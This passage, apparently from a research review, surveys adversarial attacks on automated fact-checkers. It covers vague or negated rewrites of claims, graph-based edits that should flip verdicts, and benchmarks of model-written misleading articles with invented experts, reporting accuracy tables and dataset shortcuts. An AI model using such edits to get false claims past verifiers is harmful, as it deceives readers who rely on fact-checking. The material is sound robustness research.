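| Slogan | 29.4 | 22.6 | 28.8 | 31.9 |
| Repetition | 8.7 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| Average of all 15 | 17.4 | 8.0 | 15.9 | 12.1 |

Vague wording harms both search and verdict, because it removes the names and figures that a search needs and leaves less for the evidence to contradict. Repetition mainly affects the verdict, since the query still contains the important words. The findings on search may not apply to verifiers that write their own queries. A model that recognises a film from a vague description can search for its title, though DECEIVE-AFC's results suggest that indirect wording can still cause problems. Leite and colleagues didn't run search and verdict together, so they didn't measure how the two losses combine.

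### Editing a graph of the sentence

*AdvERSEM* (Dhole, Chandradevan and Agichtein, 2025) chooses in advance how a claim's meaning will change. GPT-4o converts the claim into a graph of who did what to whom, makes one specified edit and turns the graph back into a sentence. Adding a negation, for instance, should reverse the verdict. When a claim is rewritten freely, the tester has to check afterwards whether its meaning has changed.

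The edits were much less reliable when they were meant to reverse the verdict. GPT-4o also checked each new claim against the original, and people then reviewed a sample. The reviewers agreed with the label on 23 of 24 claims whose verdict should have stayed the same, but on only 13 of 33 whose verdict should have been reversed. Dhole and colleagues therefore corrected by hand a test set of 200 claims based on 20 claims from FEVER 2.0.

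The table gives accuracy in per cent on this set. The models chose between "supported" and "refuted", so guessing would score 50%. The first three are prompted verifiers, and the last is GPT-4o-mini after fine-tuning on ordinary and edited claims.

| Edit | Right verdict | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a topic | unchanged | 90 | 85 | 90 | 95 |
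| Add a source | unchanged | 80 | 80 | 80 | 90 |
| Add a related event | unchanged | 90 | 85 | 90 | 95 |
| Reverse the structure | unchanged | 95 | 80 | 85 | 85 |
| Shift the focus | unchanged | 90 | 80 | 75 | 80 |
| Add a hedge | unchanged | 90 | 85 | 90 | 90 |
| Add a hedge | reversed | 50 | 60 | 60 | 80 |
| Add "not" | reversed | 65 | 88 | 65 | 94 |
| Remove "not" | reversed | 67 | 67 | 67 | 67 |
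| Add a word such as "hardly" | reversed | 60 | 60 | 70 | 80 |
| Reverse with other adverbs | reversed | 53 | 67 | 68 | 79 |

GPT-4o averaged about 89% when the verdict should stay the same and 57% when it should reverse. Small models also had trouble with negated text in tests by Seo and colleagues. Most rows cover about 20 claims, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 22 points. The row for removing "not" covers only three claims. The overall contrast is more reliable than any single row, but it describes models from 2024 and early 2025.

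Some of the labels are doubtful even in principle. One published example of a hedge meant to reverse the verdict says that the general public "doubts" that Andrew Kevin Walker was born in 1864 and is a screenwriter. That is a claim about public opinion, which a biography can't settle. Adding "according to industry insiders" is supposed to leave the verdict unchanged, but it introduces a source that the evidence may not mention. A tester who controls the edit knows exactly what changed in the sentence but can't be sure the new verdict is correct.

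Dhole and colleagues also report low scores on larger sets of edited claims that nobody corrected by hand. If the sample of 33 is typical, only about 39% of the reversed labels in those sets are right, so even a perfect verifier would score about 39% on those claims. The low scores are therefore little evidence of how well the models check claims.

### Benchmarks and training data

Language models can also write whole articles for testing fact-checkers. For *VEX-Bench*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for a total of 5,880 misleading articles, using seven prompting methods. Some prompts asked for an invented story, and others asked for a distorted version of a real news report. A fact-checking agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then searched the web for evidence on the usable articles.

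An article cost 1.45 US cents to write and 17.86 cents to check, on average. The ratio of checking cost to writing cost ranged from 3.6 for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 169 for Grok 4.1 Fast, mainly because writing costs differed. These estimates cover only model and search fees, so checks that need a human expert would widen the gap.

VEX-Bench measures the burden on fact-checkers, but it can't show how often a verifier is fooled because it has no independent label for each claim. Depending on the prompting method, the agent judged 25% to 83% of the claims in the distorted reports to be supported, compared with about 96% in the original reports. Some of the "supported" verdicts on the distorted reports may be correct, since a misleading article can contain many true statements.

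The models that wrote the articles often cited real institutions but invented the experts who spoke for them. Most of the invented names were unique, but each model reused a small set of them. Huang and colleagues suggest that these reused names could help identify which model wrote an article. A verifier trained on the articles could also learn the shortcut of rejecting any claim that quotes one of these invented experts.

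The way a dataset produces its false claims can also create shortcuts. *SciClaimHunt* (2025) starts with true claims about scientific papers and produces false ones in several ways, including having Llama write strong negations, altering numbers and pairing a claim with the wrong paper. A verifier could learn from the negations to associate "not" with "refuted", as BERT did from FEVER. The dataset also labels the mismatched pairs "refuted", which teaches a different error. A paper on another subject usually doesn't contradict a claim, so the right verdict would be "not enough information".

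*Beyond Translation* (2025) used Mistral 7B to write supported, refuted and undecided claims from the same Wikipedia sentences. Because the model wrote all three kinds, a verifier can't infer the verdict from signs of machine writing alone. But each kind had its own prompt, so refuted claims may still be phrased differently from supported ones. Training a verifier on the claims without evidence would reveal such differences, as it did for FEVER.

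Counterfactual pairs are a more direct remedy. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) prompts a model to edit the evidence as little as possible so that the unchanged claim gets a different label. A phrase such as "is outdoors", which appears mostly in claims that follow from the evidence, then stops predicting the label, as it does with the mirror-image pairs that Schuster and colleagues wrote by hand. But the model's edits may leave traces in the evidence that predict the label instead. To prevent that, the developer can also have the model make edits that don't change the label, so that edited evidence appears with every label.

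A model that both writes and judges claims may repeat its own mistakes. *DUEL* (2026) trains two copies of a model on images. One copy writes a true claim and a slightly altered false one, and the other judges them. The method uses no human labels or outside verifier, so if both copies misread an image in the same way, the training will reward a wrong verdict.

Using several models to generate text should reduce the influence of any one model's patterns. Niwa and colleagues drew the answers for their benchmark from eleven models to get a wider range of errors. Leite and colleagues repeated their FEVEROUS attack with Llama 3 8B as the writer, and RoBERTa's accuracy was 72.7%, compared with 72.6% on Qwen's rewrites. The effect therefore isn't specific to Qwen, though both writers are small open models.

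Training on generated attacks seems to help against similar attacks. Fine-tuning on ordinary FEVER 2.0 claims raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on Dhole and colleagues' hand-corrected set from 77.3% to 79.3%, and including edited claims in the training data raised it to 86.4%. On unaltered FEVER 2.0 claims, the edited examples added only 1.2 points, or about one claim. Average accuracy on edited AVeriTeC claims was also higher with the edited training examples (67.4%) than without them (62.1%).

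GPT-4o made the edits for both training and testing, so some of the gain may come from familiarity with its phrasing. In Aarnes and Setty's work on altered numbers, training on changed claims didn't prepare their verifier for changed evidence, which is another reason for caution. A stronger test would use the same kinds of edit, written by people or by a model that didn't contribute to the training data.
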